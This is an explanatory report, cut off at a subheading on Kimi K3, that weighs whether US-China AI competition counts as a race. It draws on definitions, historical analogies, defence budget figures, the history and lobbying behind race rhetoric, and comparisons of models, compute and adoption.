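# Is US and Chinese AI competition a race, and what does each side need to understand about the other?

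## What would make AI competition between the United States and China a race

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use artificial intelligence, and American officials use it often. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring that the country was racing for "global dominance" in the technology. Many researchers dislike the name. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no race to win, while other writers object only to the phrase "arms race". They disagree partly about facts, above all what China's government wants, and partly about what counts as a race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University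 of Pennsylvania, uses no single definition. Its editors cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the two countries alone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, though since September 2026 US government documents have also used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run frontier models with large amounts of computing power, or compute. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

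Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change many industries and bring their benefits as they spread. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, found that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense once he had learned this term. Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

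### Four tests

A race is a contest in which rivals pursue the same goal, respond to each other's progress, and value being first for its own sake. That gives four tests:

- Shared goal: both sides are trying to reach the same thing.
- Finish or prize: there is a finish line, or at least a reward for arriving first that later arrivals do not get.
- Awareness: each side knows that the other is competing.
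- Response: each side changes what it does when the other pulls ahead or falls back.

A rivalry can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. American and Chinese AI companies watch one another. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson cite this as evidence against a race, since the leader's success helped the follower. It is still good evidence of awareness and response, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI gained anything lasting by being four months early.

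People in AI say they are racing and act as if they are. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace compares anyone who doubts that they are racing to someone who watches chess champions play hard and insists that this is no chess tournament. But she also holds that going fast is not clearly in a competitor's own interest. The prize test therefore contains two questions, whether a prize exists and whether the competitors believe one does, and belief is enough to change behaviour. Karl Mueller makes a similar point about AGI and war in the RAND collection, that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, whether or not they are right.

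### The Moon, the light bulb and the bomb

The space race passed all four tests. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for the same visible feats, each followed the other's launches, and the public could see on television when Americans had reached the Moon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work in which Barnhart attributes much of the race to prestige, which goes mostly to whoever arrives first. In its plan, the White House promises a win "just like we won the space race".

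Countries electrified their factories and homes over decades and borrowed one another's methods. There was no day when one country finished first and left the rest without electricity. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, groups AI with electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

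The atomic bomb is a harder case. Roggeveen points out that it mattered a great deal who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but that coming second or even fourth made a less obvious difference in the Cold War. For Roggeveen, whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on whether the two countries are already struggling for survival or only competing for advantage.

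Dean Ball, who helped write the American plan, has made one of the better-known complaints about the word "race". "I don't love the title," he writes in *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He would prefer to call it an unbounded competition in technology, science and economics, though he concedes that this would not fit on a title page. He asks, "the AI race to where?" The Moon was a known place, but Ball argues that nobody knows where AI is going, including himself, OpenAI and both governments. He pictures two ships that expect to find India and may well hit a new continent. He adds that the two countries understand the competition very differently. In his view, America is betting on compute and ever more capable models, while China is concentrating on robots and other hardware, following the best models closely, and putting today's AI to work.

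Despite the joke in his title, Ball thinks both countries sense that it is better to arrive first, and that they are probably right. They could be racing without knowing the destination, as prospectors have raced for gold that nobody had yet located. But his argument weakens the claim that they share a goal, and if they want different things from AI, they are not obviously racing. Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a prize, arguing that a country could win for good only by using its lead to disable the other permanently, through conquest, the destruction of its capacity to do AI research, or a threat of annihilation. Few people who speak of winning the race say that they mean this.

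### Five claims in one word

Justin Sherman, in an essay that HSToday summarises, objects that talk of an AI arms race treats many different technologies as one. Such talk also treats different contests as one. People use the word "race" to make at least five separate claims, and each would need different facts to be true.

The race to AGI or superintelligence has the highest stakes. It is a real race only if both governments, or companies they back, are trying to build such a system, and the first to succeed would gain an advantage the second could not soon match. People who expect such an advantage usually attribute it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Wang describes an argument he encountered in San Francisco that an AI past some threshold might need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence,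 and that its owner could then cripple an enemy's command systems or gain a scientific lead that nobody could close. On this view, a lead of a few months would be worth almost any sacrifice.

Wang himself doubts it, because Chinese labs are not years behind American ones. Unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement is the strongest argument for a durable lead, but they reply that growth would have to be exponential, whereas most technologies have diminishing returns, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would slow it. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, questions how much a lead would be worth. He argues that even a state with AGI could not count on destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, since it could never rehearse the attack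 under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, random movement and computers with no network connection.

The question remains open, and it depends mainly on how fast self-improvement would run compared with the gap between the labs. A gap of months could matter a great deal if self-improvement took weeks, but would hardly matter if it took years. Ball thinks a contest for a shared goal has not started, because China would first have to become convinced of AGI or feel threatened enough by frontier AI to see its strategic importance. He expects the world to be much more dangerous if that happens.

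A race to build the best current models is more plausible. Companies in both countries build the same kind of product, compare it on the same benchmarks and respond to each other within months, though who leads depends on the measure. The prize is again in doubt, because a lead in models is hard to keep. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The American company Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those technologies depend on factories,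 capital and craft knowledge, which are much harder to copy than an idea in a paper. This suggests a lead in chips could last longer than a lead in models.

A race to put AI into widespread use would resemble electrification, with no finish line but a real benefit to being early. Scharre's evidence comes from the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialised late, increased its output per person by only 7 per cent. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent by 1900. Military power followed these economic changes. Scharre therefore accepts that nations may be in a technology race to adopt AI, though he rejects the term "arms race". But the latecomers in his examples were decades behind, so the figures give countries reason to fear missing the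 technology but are little evidence of the harm from adopting it two years after a rival. Competition over adoption also meets the four tests only loosely, because one country's use of AI in its hospitals does not stop another from doing the same.

The fourth claim concerns world markets and standards. The White House plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. For this to be a race, early customers would have to stay because a country that had built its offices and public services around one supplier's models would find it hard to switch, as companies once did with computer operating systems. Critics of the race metaphor disagree about whether this would happen. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI products and expect buyers to switch according to price and convenience, though they concede that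 there are strong arguments on both sides. Ball thinks that people underrate sticky habits, network effects and platforms, and that American companies are good at these things. If Ball is right, the market is worth racing for even if the models are easy to copy.

### Is there an arms race in military AI?

The remaining claim, that the competition is an arms race, uses a term with a technical definition, which Scharre takes from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Other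 scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for rapid growth of some kind. The naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example.

Scharre builds on Heather Roff, who wrote that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He argues that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that most of its uses are civilian. He also argues that although the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, military spending on AI was far too small for an arms race. The Pentagon spent about 0.7 per cent of its budget on AI research in 2020. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* suggests that people who announce an arms race are usually pressing for more spending, criticising those in office, or seeking measures against the risks.

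The argument that AI is not a weapon is a reason not to call the whole competition an "arms race", but it is a weaker reason to reject the term for military uses of AI. Steam engines were also a general-purpose technology, and Britain and Germany still built rival battle fleets powered by them. Hatz, reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military applications. Hatz cites later work by Scharre as an example.

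American figures for military AI spending have changed a good deal since 2021, and they come from counts that do not match. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the Pentagon's requests for AI. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre roughly estimated AI's share of the budget and called the contest an "adoption competition". Six months later, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, requested sums on a different scale in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

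| Budget year | US figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | AI-related research and development, as estimated by Bloomberg Government | Scharre |
| 2021 | about $0.8 billion | Pentagon request for AI | Transformer |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | Pentagon request for AI | Transformer |
| 2025 | roughly 1% of the budget | AI, in Scharre's spoken estimate | Rodriguez |
| 2027 (request) | $48.9 billion | AI computing infrastructure, AI projects and a classified AI programme | Department of War |
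| 2027 (request) | $53.6 billion | Drones, with logistics and defences against drones | Department of War |

The two requests for 2027 come to $102.5 billion, about 7 per cent of the department's total request. The US government says its total defence request is 44 per cent above 2026. If Congress granted the full request, American spending would exceed Wallace's threshold several times over.

Congress probably will not approve the $102.5 billion, all of which depends on a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that total defence spending would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*). That would be hardly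 any growth, since defence spending in 2026 was already about $1 trillion.

Drone spending could still rise within a flat budget. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received $225.9 million in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts its 2027 request at $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion of that is in the ordinary budget, but even this would be more than four times the 2026 figure. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department would consider giving up expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if the bill failed. Wallace's test measures total outlays, so it would not detect such a shift.

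The growth is also hard to attribute to China. The reconciliation request includes $29.9 billion for run-down barracks and other facilities, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China.

Establishing that two countries are in an arms race requires evidence about both, and there are few figures for China. Beijing does not publish its spending on military AI. ChinaPower's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, updated September 2026) warns that the official defence budget is incomplete even for ordinary forces. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China's military spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third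 straight year* (2026) by the staff of ChinaTechNews. That total includes ships and aircraft as well as software, so we cannot tell from it how much went on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States, but his company was pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget at the time. The case for an arms race in military AI, as Wallace defines one, is therefore unproven, and better American figures alone could not prove it.

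Scharre worries more about a race in speed, which might never show up in military budgets. Biologists speak of an arms race when predator and prey adapt to each other without either gaining an advantage, and he thinks armies could do the same with the speed of their decisions. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel forced to follow, even when the machines decide badly. Stock markets have had a similar problem with automated trading and sudden crashes, but regulators can halt trading, and a war has no regulator. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sees the same pressure as a reason to move faster. Military AI "is going to be a race", he said when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more of it, "and therefore speed wins".

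## Where did the idea of an AI race come from, and who promotes it?

In 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China. *Transformer* traces the idea to the reaction in American defence and technology circles. For example, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the coming contest would matter at least as much as the space race. In meetings with American intelligence officials the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and said his company would need billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to the *New Yorker*.

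Mark Zuckerberg made a version of the argument publicly when he testified to the Senate in 2018. The hearing was mainly about privacy, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. But Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, also warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules.

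Critics noticed the new language early. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety. But they also thought the talk reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced its ambitions. In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, drew attention to the growing use of the "AI arms race" frame.

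The idea gained official standing in 2021 with the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Wired* traced much of the work on these controls to a few officials who had known each other at the White House science office and at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason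 Matheny, had also worked for the commission.

### From economic rivalry to a race for AGI

Those controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the early talk of "winning" concerned the economy, as Graylin and Triolo recall in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. After ChatGPT, a more extreme version spread among officials and advisers in Washington, who came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. Much of what Congress heard about AI in this period came from the industry. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings overwhelmingly represented technology companies.

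Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the strong version in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He also thought recursive self-improvement could make a lead of a few months decisive, leaving older armed forces hopelessly outclassed, even those with nuclear weapons. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and become a formidable competitor, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

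Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in an essay of the same year, "Machines of Loving Grace". Under this strategy, a group of democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining them, with stronger armed forces to fall back on if those countries refused. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

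In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". They point out that its supporters rarely promise that the democracies will win, and that these supporters regard China as a serious contender. The argument for racing relies heavily on this uncertainty, because America could slow down if it were sure to win and would have less reason to start if it were sure to lose. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction reject this assumption.

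In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Altman had warned officials about such a project in China seven years earlier.

### The reception of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. CJR, a journalism review, recounts that the model was roughly as capable as recent ones from OpenAI, though DeepSeek had used far less money and hardware. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, soon repeated the phrase on the Senate floor. On 27 January Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

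Americans drew opposite lessons from the model. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Some people decided that the chip controls had been futile or even counterproductive, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Sam Winter-Levy replied, in a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that DeepSeek's chief executive had called access to computing power its main obstacle. Winter-Levy's argument is stronger, because even a company with efficient methods can run more experiments and serve more users if it has more chips.

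In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after its release. They used US government documents, articles from Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Across all four sources, they followed the themes of national sovereignty, the scale of computing, and openness, and asked how each theme tied a physical thing, such as a chip or a data centre, to a political story.

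Their clearest result concerns the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its model. Nvidia had designed it with reduced performance so that it could sell it in China under the American rules. The four groups understood it as follows:

| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia |

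A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around US export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet described the controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry, and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu were also pleased with DeepSeek, but noted it still relied on CUDA, the software programmers use to run Nvidia's chips.

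Liu and Widder think these readings are self-reinforcing. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, the restrictions lead to developments such as a weakened chip, and officials then cite those developments as proof of the race. When a Chinese lab did well with the weakened chips, the House committee took it as grounds for stricter controls. Both governments kept pursuing scale despite the gains in efficiency, and American officials argued that cheap Chinese models made building data centres more urgent. Every major Chinese release since then, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has prompted Americans to ask again who is winning.

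The study covers only one model over a few months, and the people who discuss chips on Reddit and Zhihu are technology enthusiasts rather than a representative sample of either public. Chinese users also have to consider the censors. The official texts are not quite equivalent, because a congressional committee is trying to change policy, while a state news agency is mostly trying to present policy favorably. Each label gives only the dominant reading of a large body of text and may hide a good deal of disagreement within it. A comparison of commentary also cannot establish Liu and Widder's conclusion that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Officials in both countries treated R1 as a move in a contest, which is some evidence that each side knows it has a rival.

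### What companies have used the idea for

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest account of who promotes the idea of an AI race. It traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to argue for policies that suit it. One of the four wrote Transformer's article, which draws largely on the paper. The paper draws on documents including newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, industry papers, submissions to government, and records of contracts and donations. Its main finding is that companies have cited China to argue for almost everything they wanted, including things that conflict with each other.

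| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, which supplies AI data and software | "America Must Win the AI War", in a full-page advertisement addressed to Trump | A five-point plan to beat China; earlier, a larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Palantir, which sells software to armed forces | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm | A safety bill in California would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required companies to test powerful models |
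| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | Uncoordinated state laws would help China "surge ahead" | Fewer state laws on AI |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Faster building of data centres, more use of AI in government, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
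| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser controls on chip exports |

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it with every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that Google also told the White House that there was a global competition and that policy decisions would determine the outcome. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. This belief depends on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three, and cites figures showing that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

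Companies increasingly ask the government for help as well as asking to be left alone. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a move from resisting regulation to seeking industrial policy, in which the government makes it easier to build data centres and promotes the use of AI while restricting exports to China. Palantir has also won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million in 2022.

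Anthropic and Nvidia, both in the table, agree that America is competing with China and should win, but they disagree about whether China should be able to buy American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales of the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market. He argued that America was better off if China depended on American designs, as Phenomenal World (2025) reports, and Trump agreed. Believing in the race therefore does not settle which chip policy a government should choose, and each company drew the conclusion that matched its business.

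It is harder to show that the lobbying worked. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal would get it done. But in 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it, and the ban passed the House of Representatives but never became law. Palantir and Scale AI might have won their contracts without invoking China, because they sell things that armed forces want. Companies also make similar arguments where China is less prominent. A study led by Abeba Birhane, described in Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, found that large AI companies often claim that regulation stifles innovation and that red tape harms the national interest. If they couldn't point to China, they would probably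 still have opposed many of the same rules, though perhaps less effectively.

The critics have their own positions and funders, so a reader who doubts the case for a race because of who funds its advocates has the same reason to doubt the critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge who works on the risks of advanced AI and wants the United States to cooperate with China on them. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded work at CSET and RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses all this. Coefficient Giving has thus supported institutions that helped shape the policy of containing China and the publication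 that now criticises the thinking behind that policy.

### Is the race a "dangerous fiction"?

In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the belief that the United States and China are racing towards AI so powerful that the winner will dominate the world permanently. He accepts that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is in this race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. They saw no sign in 2025 of a large Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style project, and noted that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the belief is dangerous partly because it could cause the race it describes.

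Trump said in a July 2025 speech, quoted in ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, that "America is the country that started the AI race", and then promised that America would win it. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one lab reaches a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He said he finds nothing so messianic in most Chinese discussion.

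The lobbying evidence does little to prove that the race is a fiction, however, because a company can profit from a true claim. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning was convenient for Facebook, but Chinese companies did become serious competitors in AI. The claim has to be tested against what China is doing. A Lawfare essay likewise sets motives aside and argues that American superiority in AI brings real but marginal benefits, which do not justify exempting AI from the usual cost-benefit analysis.

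Many promoters also seem to believe what they say, and Transformer acknowledges that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it later reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would make the same investments, even if a sceptic could see the essay as an advertisement for the fund. Officials in the Biden White House were not selling chips, yet Axios reporters found that every background conversation with the president's senior staff came back to China. Not all believers welcome the race. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, and is scathing about the people leading both.

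Not all American supporters of the race accept the version that Ó hÉigeartaigh attacks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly warns that China will build the foundations of a future full of AI unless America spreads its own products. This argument would hold even if China were not racing to superintelligence.

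Chinese sources give more reason to doubt that the race is mainly an American invention. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of America. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Age", 2025) that DeepSeek had made AI a key bargaining chip in geopolitics. *China's AI Gambit*, by Liu Shaoshan, a leading Chinese researcher on robots and other embodied AI, sets out a plan for using open-source models to spread Chinese standards, modelled on how America spread internet protocols. The Sputnik comparison has also been applied to both countries. *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023), a study of how Chinese officials and companies talk about AI, used it well before Andreessen did about DeepSeek.

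Some foreign analysts conclude that the ambition comes from China's top leadership. Williams (2025) writes that Xi Jinping's determination is driving the party to "outpace the United States in AI", and that local governments and companies are working out how to do so. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has moved between promoting and controlling AI since 2017 as its view of its economy and its technological position relative to others has changed. Its policy is therefore, at least in part, a response to a rival's progress.

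But most of these sources are about industry, standards, prestige and freedom from American restrictions. They show that China wants to catch up and in some areas to overtake, which Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts. He and Loke call continued rivalry inevitable for now. None of the sources shows that Chinese leaders expect the first country to build a superintelligence to rule the others. On this evidence the strong story is mainly American, while the broader idea of a technological contest is common to both countries. Calling the whole rivalry a "fiction" is too strong, though the word is fair for confident claims that Beijing is already sprinting towards AGI.

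The attitude that critics associate with Silicon Valley also exists in Chinese labs. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published in September 2026. Liu specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match his work within six months or a year. He keeps going because other companies would build the same models without him. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race", he writes. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he trusts Anthropic the least. His post is one engineer's view and doesn't show what the Chinese government wants.

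## Who is ahead, and by which measure?

The United States leads China in AI model quality, chips and total compute. China leads in factory robots and new power plants, and its companies publish the best open-weight models. Neither country has a clear lead in putting AI to use.

The most useful figures on models come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, and from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. In Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. On 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese Models All Drop Out of the Top Ten: Has the Gap Widened Again?") reported that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came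 twelfth in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

Compute is harder to count, because the two countries use different chips. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, though the number could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. *How far behind Nvidia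 is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two countries' leading chip designers.

The remaining figures in the table come from three think tanks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* covers spending, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects surveys of AI use and counts of robots. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire assesses Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

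| Measure | United States | China | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's score | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | December 2026, Huxiu |
| Average lag in models | None | 7 months | 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI |
| Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | About 8 months | April 2026, CAISI |
| Total compute | About 7 times China's | | November 2026, Freedom Frequency |
| Largest data centres | Colossus 2, about 14 times Horinger | Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents; two others may be slightly larger | November 2026, Cottier and Bye |
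| Investment | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | $53 billion planned by Alibaba over three years | Brookings |
| Chip production, in total compute | Nvidia, about 25 times Huawei | | September 2026, Somala and Bye |
| Best open-weight model | | Probably Kimi K3 | July 2026, CFR |
| Organisations using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | March 2025, McKinsey survey in CSIS |
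| Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% | November 2025, Microsoft estimate in CSIS |
| Factory robots in operation | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | 2024, CSIS |
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | About 200 gigawatts | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts | November 2026, Freedom Frequency |

The investment figures are not directly comparable, because one Chinese company's spending does not represent the whole country's. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. That is about $106 billion a year, still less than a sixth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

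### How testers measure a lag in months

A lag of eight months means the best Chinese model is about as good as the best American model was eight months earlier. To measure the lag, a tester gives models from both countries the same tasks, combines each model's results into one score, and looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

CAISI gets its scores from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

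p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales the capabilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving any given task. The American model that scored closest to V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

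These lags are less precise than they look. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, which makes the lag about seven and a half months. But V3.2's margin of error runs from 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached the bottom of that range in January, and Grok 4, from the American company xAI, passed the top in July. The lag could therefore be less than five months or at least ten.

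### Kimi K3 and the disagreement over the gap

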